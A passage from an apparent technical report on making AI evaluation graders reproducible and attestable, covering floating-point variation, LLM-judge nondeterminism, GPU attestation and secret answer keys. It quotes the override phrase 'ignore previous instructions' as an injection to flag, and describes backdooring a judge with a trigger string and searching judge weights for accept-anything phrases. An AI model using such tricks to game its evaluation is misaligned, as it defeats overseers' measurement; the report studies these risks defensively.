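This variation affects language models far more than small graders because language models add up so many products. In tests in *EigenAI* (2026), outputs always matched on GPUs of the same type but never between an A100 and an H100.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to avoid fractions. If the three parts of the answer earn 1, 2 and 3 points and the pass mark is "more than 6", every machine gets a total of 6 in any order and rejects the answer. Fractions whose denominators are powers of two, such as 0.25, can also be safe. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* notes that multiples of such a fraction add up exactly in any order as long as the totals fit in the 53 binary digits of a double-precision number.

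When answers contain fractions, the grader can represent them exactly, for example with Python's `Fraction` type. Exact fractions are somewhat slower and can't represent π or √2. They can also change verdicts at the edge of the tolerance. If the reference is 1, the answer is 1.1 and the tolerance is 10%, a grader using exact fractions finds the answer exactly at the limit and accepts it. A grader using double precision computes a difference of 0.10000000000000009 and rejects it. The exact verdict is easier to defend, but the parties should know that switching to exact fractions affects such cases.

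If a sum has to use floating point, the grader can add without intermediate rounding and round once at the end. A given list has only one correctly rounded total, as *CertiSum* (2026) points out, so the order of addition no longer matters. Python's `math.fsum` provides this method. Using a single thread is a weaker fix because it removes variation from scheduling but not from vector width. Either fix adds negligible time for 500 short answers.

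Compiled libraries take more work. The parties can stop a compiler from fusing operations with an option such as `-ffp-contract=off`, but they then have to build the library themselves. Alternatively, they can include a math library that runs the same simple code on every processor. On Intel and AMD machines, they can also turn off the GNU C Library's FMA and vector versions with a setting called a tunable. Coopersmith (2026), in *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs*, forwarded release notes that introduce a system-wide file for tunables. The parties could put this file in the measured image, but according to the notes, its format may change between releases. The setting has no effect on libraries such as NumPy that select their own routines.

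As a last resort, the parties can agree on a processor model and write it into the run record. This requires no code changes, but it restricts where they can run the grader, and a regulator may struggle to find the same model years later. Thread order can still vary. The operator's hypervisor can also hide some processor features from a virtual machine, so the grader may use a different routine even on the same model.

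Randompack, a C library for generating random numbers, shows that several of these remedies work together. Some of its methods draw a candidate number and use a logarithm or exponential to decide whether to keep it, so a tiny error could change that decision and every number after it. Jónasson therefore computes these functions with OpenLibm, a portable math library, and turns off compiler optimizations that can change floating-point results. The results were identical to the last bit with four compilers on Apple, Windows and several Linux systems. OpenLibm doesn't always round correctly, but reproducibility only requires that every machine get the same result.

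By default, Randompack uses a faster library for some distributions, and their results can differ by a few units in the last place. A "bitexact" setting removes these differences for every distribution except the multivariate normal. It makes five distributions two to four times slower and most of the others a few percent slower.

The grader from the worked build needs few of these measures. SymPy does its numerical work with mpmath, which builds high-precision numbers from integers and so mostly avoids the processor's floating-point arithmetic. The main risk is any line that converts an answer to a Python `float`, such as the tolerance check. Using exact fractions in those lines, where the answers allow it, is easier than controlling the hardware.

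### Progress toward correctly rounded functions

For every input x, a correctly rounded math library returns rnd(f(x)), the exact mathematical value rounded once. Only one number fits that definition, so all such libraries give the same output on every platform, as Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026) write in *ZIV*.

Correct rounding is difficult because an exact value can lie extremely close to the midpoint between two numbers the format can represent, and the library then needs many more digits to tell which is nearer. Abraham Ziv's 1991 method computes a quick approximation, checks whether its error could affect the rounding, and repeats the calculation with more precision only if it could. Other researchers have since found the hardest inputs for many functions, so programmers know the most precision those functions will ever need. *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats*,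 a status page updated in July 2026, links to a public collection of these inputs.

Speed used to be the main objection to correctly rounded math libraries. CRLibm, an early one, was usually five to ten times slower than an ordinary library. Anderson, Cornea and colleagues (2026), in *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications*, measured smaller slowdowns on Intel processors. Their single-precision vector functions took about 2.4 times as long as slightly less accurate ones, and their experimental double-precision versions of 2ˣ and the logarithm took about 1.8 times as long. A grader calls these functions so rarely that neither slowdown would matter.

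The number of functions with correctly rounded versions is growing quickly. CORE-MATH, an open-source collection, includes every single- and double-precision function in the current C standard, C23, except one. System libraries are catching up. In February, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* that at least one library had a correctly rounded double-precision version of every one-argument function in the older C99 standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh. The GNU library added cosh, sinh and tanh in July. By August, according to Zimmermann, Intel's library offered a correctly rounded `cr_log` alongside `log`.

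The standards don't yet require any of this. C23 reserves names that begin with `cr_` for correctly rounded functions, but a program can't assume that a library provides them. The C committee's floating-point group was still settling its wording on correct rounding in August (CFP, 2026). The current edition of IEEE 754, which IEEE says expires in 2029, only recommends correct rounding for these functions. Lee and colleagues expect the next edition to require it for core functions, while Anderson and colleagues say only that it "might" do so. *Correctly-rounded evaluation of a function*, a survey by four specialists, argues for the requirement.

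Until then, two parties who need logarithms in a grader should include a particular library in the image. Python's `math.log` uses the system's C library, so the parties have to replace that library or call another one explicitly. Even a requirement in the standard wouldn't rule out bugs. IEEE 754 already requires correct rounding for FMAs, yet release 2.44 of the GNU C library fixed an `fma` function that gave wrong results.

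### Other hidden inputs

Python chooses a random hash seed each time it starts, and the seed affects the order in which a program goes through a set of strings. Suppose a model answers "3 or 5" and the reference is 5. A grader that puts both candidates in a set and checks only the first may return "correct" on one run and "incorrect" on the next. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to 0 makes the order repeatable, but Python ignores the variable in its isolated mode. Sorting the candidates is safer, and a rule against giving two answers is better still.

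Some graders use random numbers on purpose, for example to compare two formulas quickly by substituting a random value for x and checking whether the results agree. If the reference is x and the answer is |x|, one test point drawn evenly from −10 to 10 gives the wrong verdict half the time. Testing several points that include negative numbers would catch the error. A fixed seed makes the test repeatable, provided the random number generator behaves the same on every machine. But an owner who knew the seed could compute the right values at those points and submit a curve through them instead of the formula. The enclave can prevent this by drawing the seed after both files have arrived. It can then add the seed to the run record so that the test can be repeated.

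The rounding mode is a hidden input too. *Correctly rounded floating-point maths functions*, a C++ proposal, explains that each thread has its own mode and that library code must restore it after changing it. If it doesn't, later calculations in that thread round differently. *RLIBM-MULTIROUND* (Park, Kim and Nagarakatte, 2025) presents functions that return correctly rounded results under any of four standard modes. For a small grader, it's enough to start a new process for each answer and check the mode before grading.

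The other common inputs have simple fixes:

| Input | How it can change a verdict | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Locale (language and region settings) | Some C functions read "1,5" as 1.5 with German settings and as 1 with American ones | Set one locale and write an explicit rule for decimal commas |
| Time zone | 23:30 on 31 December in London is already the next year in Singapore | Use UTC and require a time zone in every answer that contains a time |
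| Environment variables | `PYTHONPATH` can make Python load a different copy of SymPy | Start with an empty environment and set only the agreed variables |
| File order | If two files define the same unit and the later one overrides the earlier, the result depends on the order in which the disk lists them | Sort the file names |

A startup script inside the image can apply all of these fixes, and the measurement then covers them. The measurement doesn't cover values the operator passes in at launch, so the script has to discard those.

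### Time limits

A symbolic comparison can run for a long time, so graders usually impose a limit. In Xin's audit, each comparison ran in its own process for at most five seconds. Suppose an answer is correct but SymPy takes 4.6 seconds to confirm it on the owner's machine. In an enclave that is 10% slower, like the one Schnabl and colleagues tested, the comparison would need 5.1 seconds and time out. A grader that counts timeouts as wrong answers would mark the answer correct on the owner's machine and incorrect in the enclave, even though the code hash is the same on both.

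An operator can also cause timeouts deliberately, because it controls how much processor time the enclave gets. If the model owner operates the machine and the test measures dangerous abilities, slowing the grader would lower the score.

Xin's results suggest that timeouts are rare for short answers. Whenever a grader returned no verdict on an equivalent rewrite, it had failed to parse the answer rather than run out of time. But most of the rewrites were simple changes to short expressions, and a model can produce much longer expressions.

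Limiting the grader by steps instead of seconds keeps the verdict from depending on the machine's speed. The grader counts steps that don't vary between machines, such as instructions executed or algebraic rules applied, and stops after a fixed number. A slow enclave then takes longer but stops at the same point. Some runtimes for WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, can count instructions. In Python, the parties would have to add a counter to the grader or limit the length of the expressions it accepts.

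The step count is repeatable only if the script takes the same steps each time. SymPy reuses earlier results, so an answer may need fewer steps if a similar one came before it. Starting a new process for each answer avoids this.

If a limit in seconds is unavoidable, reaching it should give "no verdict" instead of "incorrect". Two machines may still disagree about whether an answer has a verdict, but a slow machine will no longer mark a correct answer incorrect. The parties can agree beforehand to rerun answers that got no verdict with a longer limit. It also makes sense to combine the two limits, so that a step count normally ends the comparison and a limit of several minutes stops the program if it hangs.

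### Graders that run submitted code

Programming benchmarks often grade a model by running the code it wrote against unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as required. Graders that do this are the hardest deterministic graders to make reproducible. The parties can read the grader and fix its code in advance, but the grader also runs code that the owner supplies and the evaluator can't read beforehand. That code may use threads, random numbers, the clock or the network even if the grader doesn't.

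Small chances of failure add up. Suppose each of 500 submissions goes through 20 tests, and each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing for an unrelated reason, such as a slow disk. A full run of 10,000 tests then averages one false failure, probably in a different submission each time.

Retrying failed tests until they pass would remove most false failures, but it favours the owner, because a faulty program that passes 10% of the time has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The evaluator can do better by running the reference solutions many times before the test and repairing or removing any unit test that sometimes fails.

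The grader should run each submission in a new sandbox with no network, one processor core, a fixed clock, fixed seeds, and limits on memory and instructions. It should keep the expected outputs outside the sandbox, where the submission can't read them. Multithreaded submissions may still behave unpredictably. Speed tests are also hard to reproduce, because a two-second limit is stricter on a slower machine. An instruction limit is repeatable, but it measures speed only roughly.

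A reproducible grader will accept the same incorrect fix every time if its tests are too lenient. Xin cites a finding by Rajan (2026) that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, have tests that accept incorrect fixes.

### A shared file of test cases

The parties can find many of these problems before the real grading by running the grader on a shared file of test cases. Each case contains an output, a reference answer and the verdict that both parties expect. None of the cases comes from the secret data. Besides ordinary answers, the file should include cases at the edge of a rule:

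- parts worth 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with a pass mark of "more than 0.6", in every order;
- an answer of 1.1 where the reference is 1 and the tolerance is 10%;
- an answer with two candidates, an empty answer and one with a decimal comma;
- formulas that agree for positive numbers but not for negative ones;
- a comparison that ends just below the step limit and another that goes just over it;
- inputs from the public collection of hard-to-round cases, if the grader uses functions such as logarithms.

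The file should also list important intermediate numbers in a form that preserves every bit, such as the output of Python's `float.hex`. Two machines can reach the same verdict from slightly different numbers, and that difference might flip a verdict in the real data. Randompack's tests similarly compare the raw output of several generators with published values or other implementations. Jónasson ran them on five computers with Intel and Arm processors.

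Each party runs the file on its own machine, and then the enclave runs it before either party sends secret data. They should repeat the run with different hash seeds, locales, time zones and core counts, and once on a deliberately slowed machine. If a verdict changes, they can fix the grader and agree on a new hash.

Passing all the test cases doesn't prove that the real verdicts will be reproducible. If 300 cases give the same verdicts on two machines, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, or 5 of the 500 real answers. This estimate assumes the cases are a random sample of outputs like the real ones, which hand-picked boundary cases are not. Two machines with the same processor model may also agree where a third would not. And if the parties overlooked a type of answer when they wrote both the rules and the test cases, the grader can give the same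 wrong verdict on every machine.

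## Why is a model judge harder to attest than a deterministic grader?

Two parties can hash a model judge's files, as they can a script's, and put the hash in the run record. They then need to identify everything that affects the judge's verdicts, get the same verdicts when they run it again, and predict how it will treat answers they haven't tried. The first two are engineering problems, and working solutions exist for some judges. The third is a different kind of problem because people can't read a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, the way they can read a short program.

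### What the parties have to fix

A tokenizer cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the decoding settings determine how the software picks one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the highest-scoring token, while at higher temperatures it picks partly at random. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, manages this process and calls GPU kernels, which are small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor.

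| | Rule-based grader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the verdict | `grade.py` and its libraries | Weights, tokenizer, prompt |
| Settings | Tolerance, extraction rule, step limit | Temperature, random seed, maximum length, rule for extracting the verdict |
| Supporting software | Python, system libraries | Python, system libraries, inference engine, GPU kernels |
| Number format | Exact fractions where possible | 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and the conversion method |
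| Hardware | Processor type and firmware | The same, plus GPU model, driver and firmware |
| Arrangement of the work | A new process for each answer | Batch size at each step, reuse of earlier results, split across GPUs |

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, measured how much some of these items change a model's internal values. The number format had the largest effect, followed by the software for attention (the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones) and then the GPU model. Batch size and the way the engine splits matrices across GPUs had smaller effects. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, changed the values by 1–5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 didn't change them. The parties can't easily guess which updates are harmless, so they should pin exact versions.

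Batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together, is harder to pin because no file contains it. The engine sets it during the run, so either the run record must include the batch size at every step or the settings must fix it in advance.

Hashing a model judge takes longer than hashing a script, but not long enough to be a serious problem. The estimates below assume that one processor core hashes 1 GB per second and that the grader's archive, mostly SymPy, is 30 MB.

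| Item | Approximate size | Time to hash |
|---|---|---|
| `grade.py`, about 300 lines | 12 KB | 12 microseconds |
| `grader.tar` with its libraries | 30 MB | 0.03 seconds |
| Judge with 8 billion 16-bit weights | 16 GB | 16 seconds |
| Judge with 229 billion 4-bit weights | 115 GB | 2 minutes |
| Judge with 397 billion 8-bit weights | 397 GB | 7 minutes |

The inference software might add another 10 GB. The parties can hash the largest judge in under half a minute by dividing the file among 16 cores and then hashing the list of results. Copying the weights to the GPUs is faster. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured encrypted transfers of about 10 GB per second to a single GPU. If eight GPUs each receive an eighth of the 397 GB at that speed, the copy takes about five seconds.

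### Attesting the GPU

The processor's attestation report doesn't cover the GPU, which has its own firmware and memory. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can produce their own report, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes. The GPU derives a signing key from a secret built into the chip and measurements of its firmware. It then signs a report containing 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The checking software follows a chain of certificates back to NVIDIA, using its own copy of the root certificate in case the driver supplies a false one. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching reference values from NVIDIA.

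These records describe the GPU, not the model running on it, so a measured loader in the processor's enclave still has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU. The GPU's and processor's reports also need to be linked, or an operator could attach a valid report from a GPU that did none of the work. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of enclaves, includes the GPU's evidence in one combined report and checks it alongside the processor's measurement.

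The parties computed the grader's reference values by building it themselves, but they can't do this for the GPU's firmware because it is proprietary. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is proprietary too. The parties can pin these files by hash, but they can't trace them to source code they can read, so they have to trust NVIDIA as well as the processor's manufacturer.

Protection depends on the GPU generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data on its way from the processor but not in the GPU's own memory, and it doesn't protect the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

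Confidential mode now slows models only slightly. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested one eight-GPU Blackwell machine with confidential mode on and off. A 229-billion-parameter model lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30–40%, mainly because every instruction sent separately to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel. Combining the instructions for each step into one package removed most of that loss. These figures exclude the time to start the enclave and check its reports.

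Confidential mode can also affect which kernels run. Some inference software times several kernels and keeps the fastest, but in this mode the GPU restricts precise timers so that they don't leak information. Asad and Grunseid warn that this makes the automatic choice unreliable. A different kernel may add numbers in a different order, so the parties should choose the kernel beforehand. The mode also disables a feature that some multi-GPU kernels use to exchange data, so the software uses another method. A neutral person who repeated the grading on identical GPUs without confidential mode might therefore get slightly different numbers.

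### How often verdicts change on hosted services

Much of the evidence about unstable verdicts comes from hosted services, where a company runs the judge and customers send it requests. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four judges on Google's cloud at a temperature of zero. The judges compared answers from ten models with answers from a fixed baseline model. Ayyagari ran every comparison ten times on the same answers. The flip rate is the probability that two runs of the same comparison give different verdicts.

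| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs of runs with different top-five sets, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 53% |

With Gemini, the main judge in the study, the sets of the top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs. Changes in individual verdicts mostly cancelled out over hundreds of questions. Haiku's verdicts almost never changed, but its top five often did, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place and a handful of changed verdicts was enough to swap them. The range reflects different ways of breaking exact ties.

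At a flip rate of 4.94%, about 25 of 500 verdicts would differ between two runs. If those changes were equally likely to help or hurt the owner, the score would typically move by about five answers, or one percentage point. The two parties might accept that, but a single changed verdict would alter the hash of the verdict list in the run record. Even at Haiku's rate of 0.13%, two runs over 500 answers would produce different lists about half the time.

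Grading short answers against a reference should be more stable than this, since Ayyagari's judges chose between open-ended responses that were sometimes about equally good. But the service may have stored and reused some verdicts, in which case the true flip rates would be higher than the measured ones. Ayyagari also didn't isolate what caused the flips. "Pinned" in the title means that the service reported the same model version throughout, not that anyone outside had checked the weights.

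Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found similar instability in two older OpenAI judges. At a temperature of zero, with ten trials on each of 29 questions, the flip rate (the share of trials that disagree with the majority) was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Because of that definition, these figures aren't directly comparable with Ayyagari's. If the flip rate were 2.8% on every question, two random trials would disagree about 5.4% of the time. Yagubyan's main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. If the runs at temperature zero did the same, some of the flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

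Taking a majority vote over several runs helps. In Yagubyan's data, collected at a temperature of one, 11 runs were enough on average for the majority to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability. For the less stable half of the questions, even 50 runs weren't always enough.

Neither study shows how repeatable a judge can be under the parties' own control. A customer of a hosted service can't hash the weights, see the batch size or choose the GPU, so it can't identify the judge. The provider can also withdraw the model. Ayyagari had planned to test an older version of Gemini Pro, but Google removed it from the platform during the study. A regulator who wanted to repeat a grading run a year later could have the same problem. The parties can avoid this by using an open-weight judge, whose weights anyone can download and keep.

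### Why batch size changes a result

A busy server groups requests into batches because a GPU processes many at once more efficiently. The same request sent twice may share the GPU with three other requests the first time and forty the second. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, summarizes research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identified this variation in batch size as the main reason hosted models give inconsistent outputs.

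Batch size matters because it changes how a kernel divides up its sums, and so the order of addition. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, give an example from an attention kernel written by an AI agent. For long inputs and a batch of b requests, the kernel divides each request's sum into

splits = min(64, ⌈528 / 8b⌉)

parts. With one request there are 64 parts, which keep the whole GPU busy. With eight requests there is more work to share out, so the kernel uses only 9 parts per request. Adding 64 partial totals rounds differently from adding 9.

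The resulting differences in the logits are tiny and usually don't affect which token has the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then in changing batches. The outputs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but quickly diverged after the first difference. A judge that writes 300 words of reasoning before its verdict has hundreds of chances to diverge, compared with only a few for one that returns just "Correct" or "Incorrect", and any of them could lead to a different verdict.

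A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for a request is bit-for-bit identical whatever batch the request is in. Programmers achieve this by making the kernel add numbers in the same order for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) lists matrix multiplication, attention and normalization (which rescales the model's internal values) as the main operations that need such kernels.

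The fixed order slows inference because a kernel can no longer adapt to the amount of work. In one test from an OpenAI forum thread, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues measured a 63% slowdown for one matrix multiplication. They also found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed deterministic output, SGLang switched all 11 to the slower kernels, and total speed fell from 931 to about 415 tokens per second.

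Two parties with their own enclave can more simply set the batch size to one and grade the answers in order, since no other customers share the GPU. In tests by Gond and colleagues, each of ten simultaneous requests received about 85 tokens per second. At that speed, 500 verdicts of 200 tokens each would take about 20 minutes. The parties should also stop the engine from reusing its work on the shared part of the prompt, since reuse can change the order of addition too.

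### The case that judges can be attested

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the strongest evidence that a judge can be repeatable. Ordinary versions of vLLM and another popular library gave bit-identical results on repeated runs when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and split across GPUs were fixed. Results also matched across different physical cards of the same GPU model. The number of other requests in a batch could affect a result, but their content could not.

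The exceptions were a few models with compressed integer weights. Their kernels let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. One compressed version of Qwen3-8B varied between runs with such a kernel but not with another. The parties can therefore remove this variation by choosing a different kernel or number format.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It accounts for details such as how many bits each GPU model drops when it adds a block of products. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, its results matched those of the real GPUs exactly, including all 71 million values compared in one attention block. This could help a regulator who no longer has access to the original GPU model.

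The computing time would be manageable. Suppose each of the 500 gradings involves 500 tokens, and emulation needs ten times the basic amount of computing, the minimum overhead that Cankaya suggests. Regrading on one large server processor would then take about 20 minutes for a 4-billion-parameter judge and about nine hours for a judge that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

The emulator doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. Most leading models are of this type. The emulator works only for NVIDIA GPUs, and on the H100 it can fail for inputs shorter than about 250 tokens, because cuBLAS sometimes uses undocumented kernels for them. A prompt with a short question and answer could easily be that short, so the parties may have to pad the prompt or use other kernels.

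If the judge has to share a server with other users, LLM-42 can keep the judge's outputs repeatable. The system first generates tokens quickly in ordinary batches of varying size. It then recomputes them in windows of a fixed size, so the order of addition is always the same, and releases only the tokens that match. After a mismatch, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests in the tests needed no correction, and users who don't need repeatable output can skip the check.

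Testing alone can miss cases in which a supposedly deterministic engine isn't. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang while varying batching, how the engine divides a long prompt, and whether it reuses earlier computation. vLLM's mode matched in every comparison with a Llama model. With Gemma3-4B and the same attention software, it matched in only 193 of 296 batching comparisons. Tests on the Llama model alone would not have revealed these mismatches.

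Qin and colleagues therefore built an engine, also called Vosti, and proved that it is deterministic. They call an engine deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampling state always get bit-identical logits, as long as the model and deployment stay fixed. One part of the proof shows that scheduling and memory management never change the inputs to a calculation, and another shows that the kernels always perform the relevant operations in the same order. The engine has about 14,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 65,000. All 5,488 test comparisons across seven models matched.

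The proof still relies on the compiler and the GPU working as expected. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models. It generates text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but is slower at reading prompts. That is a drawback for grading, where the judge may read a long answer and return one word.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes how to attest a judge inside an enclave. Its example is a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency signs a list of approved hashes for the model, scoring criteria, prompt and software, and publishes it in a log before any evaluation. The enclave measures the same items when it starts. For each application, the enclave signs a record that includes hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full model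 input and the output.

The cleaning step removes invisible characters and flags phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which an applicant could hide in a document to influence the score. A model owner could try to influence a model judge in the same way. Bicakci acknowledges that no fixed set of cleaning rules can catch every hidden instruction.

This design has no prototype, but its main parts exist separately. Schnabl and colleagues have run a model with attested weights in an enclave, Blackwell GPUs reduce the slowdown to a few percent, and Cankaya's results suggest that fixed conditions are enough for identical verdicts. With careful engineering, it is therefore possible to identify an open-weight judge on one GPU and repeat its verdicts. Large mixture-of-experts judges on several GPUs need more work, but nothing suggests that they are impossible to handle.

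### Reading code and reading weights

Even if the parties have done all of this and the judge returns the same 500 verdicts every time, they can't tell from its files how it will treat an answer they haven't tried. With a rule-based grader, they can often work this out from the code. A tolerance of 0.01%, for example, means the grader will accept 10,001 for 10,000. No line in a judge's weights contains such a rule, so the only practical way to learn its verdict on an answer is to run it on that answer.

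The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attestation convinces only someone who knows the attested code. Even a party that has every byte of an open-weight judge can tell very little from them about its verdicts.

The prompt is the only part of a judge's behaviour that people can read, and it doesn't reliably predict the verdict either. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and tested them on ten questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some changes may be noise, since each majority came from 20 trials and several questions were close calls. Even so, a party that carefully read and approved one wording couldn't safely assume that an equivalent wording would give the same score.

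The parties can partly replace reading with testing, by running the judge on several hundred answers that aren't secret and estimating its error rates. But these estimates only apply to similar answers, and the owner chooses the outputs that are actually graded. If the judge's weights are public, the owner can privately try millions of phrases until one makes it accept wrong answers. The evaluator could find a similar weakness in a short script by reading it, such as an `includes` check that accepts "A B C D".

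Reading the grader's code also protects against deliberate changes by one party. If the owner adds a line to `grade.py` that accepts any output containing "zq7", the evaluator will see it. If the owner instead trains a judge to accept outputs containing "zq7", the change is spread across billions of weights, and tests will miss it unless they include that string. The parties can reduce this risk by choosing a judge that someone else published before they agreed to the test, but then they are trusting the publisher instead of inspecting the grader themselves.

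One objection is that nobody reads all of a rule-based grader either, and this is largely right for a grader that relies on SymPy to compare complicated formulas. SymPy has hundreds of thousands of lines, and the LaTeX parser's generated tables are as opaque as a model's weights. Xin's audit also found that Math-Verify rejected correct fractions because of a full stop, which few of its users would have predicted. With a grader that relies on SymPy in this way, the parties have to depend on tests and on the library's reputation, much as they would with a judge.

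A large library still has advantages that a judge lacks. When the library gives a wrong verdict, a programmer can trace the error to the responsible line, fix it and work out which other verdicts will change. Retraining a judge to correct one verdict can change others unpredictably. Anyone can regenerate the parser's tables from a readable grammar, but a judge's weights come from training data and a training program, which few developers publish in full, and even the complete data would not contain an explicit grading rule.

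The parties can also make a rule-based grader smaller. If every answer is an integer, they don't need SymPy, and the comparison fits in about ten lines that both can read in a few minutes. Model judges don't get that small. The small judge that Ma and colleagues trained still has 1.5 billion parameters, which would take nearly 50 years to read at one per second.

A model judge remains harder to attest than a deterministic grader even with formal proof. The proof of Vosti covers how the engine runs a model, whatever the weights contain. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism. Proving that a judge grades correctly would first require an exact definition of a correct answer. This is easy to write for integers, which a short script can grade anyway, but nobody has such a definition for the free-form answers that make people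 want a judge.

More hashing or better GPUs won't solve this problem, but the parties can limit how much of the score depends on the judge. If the judge grades only the answers that a rule rejected and accepts 27 of them, a neutral person with access to both files can read those 27 and check each verdict in an afternoon.

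## Can a party check a grader that it may not read?

An evaluator may refuse to show the model owner its grading script because the script contains secrets, such as the answers to particular questions. It can often move those secrets into the answer key and publish the rest of the grader. If the checking method itself has to stay secret, the model owner needs other evidence about the code, but nothing available fully replaces reading it.

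### Keeping the secrets in the answer key

Trask and colleagues explain the principle with the millionaires' problem, in which two rich people want to know who has more money without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a public program that takes two numbers, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Both confirm that an enclave is running this program before they send their balances. The program can be public because all the secrets are in its inputs. Tinfoil (2026), an enclave vendor, proposes a similar arrangement for AI audits, which it calls a "verifiable clean room".

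A grader's author can easily mix the two. Suppose `grade.py` contains these lines:

```
if question == 17 and output in ["FBI", "Federal Bureau of Investigation"]:
    return "correct"
```

Publishing the script would reveal the answer to question 17. The evaluator can instead write general rules in the code and give each question an entry in the answer key:

```
question 17:  rule = text      accept = FBI | Federal Bureau of Investigation
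question 18:  rule = number    accept = 9.81      tolerance = 1%
question 19:  rule = integer   accept = 10000
```

The public code defines what "text", "number" and "integer" mean, so the owner can read every rule without learning any answers. The evaluator's commitment to the key also covers the tolerances and alternative answers.

The owner learns less from the code when the key controls more of the grading. If an entry in the key can set any tolerance, the evaluator could set it to zero for questions where it expects the model to be nearly right. If entries can contain search patterns, the key is partly a program, and the pattern `.*` would accept any one-line output. The public code should therefore reject any key that breaks agreed limits, such as a tolerance between 0.1% and 1%, at most five accepted answers per question, and no search patterns. It can also publish how many questions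 use each rule.

The evaluator can also move a model judge's instructions into the key, since they are text. But those instructions could then include "mark every answer incorrect", and a program can't enforce limits on instructions as easily as on a tolerance.

Some secrets are in the grading code itself and can't be moved into a separate key. A program that detects cheating is less useful once the model owner can read it. The checking code for a test of dangerous abilities may show what a successful answer has to do. Other graders rely on proprietary software. An evaluator that tests circuit designs, for example, may run each design through a commercial simulator whose source code it has no right to share.

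In these cases, the owner has to worry that the hidden code will copy the owner's outputs to the evaluator or grade them unfairly. Several techniques offer some evidence about hidden code, but most address only one of these worries or neither.

### Linking a binary to secret source code

With an ordinary reproducible build, the owner needs the source code to repeat the build. An attestable build removes that requirement by running the build in an enclave, which signs a statement of what went in and what came out. *Attestable builds* describes the steps:

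1. An enclave starts from a public image that contains a small supervising program and a sandbox.
2. The sandbox downloads the source code and reports its hash to the supervising program, which accepts this hash only once, before any of the downloaded code runs.
3. The build runs inside the sandbox, so a malicious build script can't change the recorded hash.
4. The supervising program receives the hash of the finished binary and requests an attestation report that covers the image, the source hash and the binary hash.
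5. The builder publishes the report in a public log, where anyone with the binary can look it up.

The build doesn't have to give the same bytes every time, because nobody has to repeat it. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro. It built the Clang compiler, the Linux kernel and five Debian packages that were still not reproducible, all without changes to their source code. Starting the enclave took about 42 seconds. Building a set of 11 projects then took 1 hour 34 minutes, which is 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes it took outside the enclave. With a stronger sandbox, the builds took 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% longer than outside the enclave. Two rivals should probably accept the slower option, because one of them wrote the build script that the sandbox has to contain. For a small grader, most of the wait would be the 42 seconds of start-up.

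The owner has to trust the enclave's manufacturer and the public image, including the compiler inside it. If the grader's build is also reproducible, the evaluator can run it in enclaves from several manufacturers and show that the results match. The owner then has to trust only one of those manufacturers, and doesn't have to decide which.

*Attestable builds* does not aim to keep the source code secret, although it says the design can be adapted to do so. Kettle, the build tool by Arko and Asad, includes a procedure for secret code. Its builder is also easier to check, because the tool and its virtual-machine image are reproducible. The owner can rebuild the image from public source code and compute the expected measurement, even though it can't do the same for the grader.

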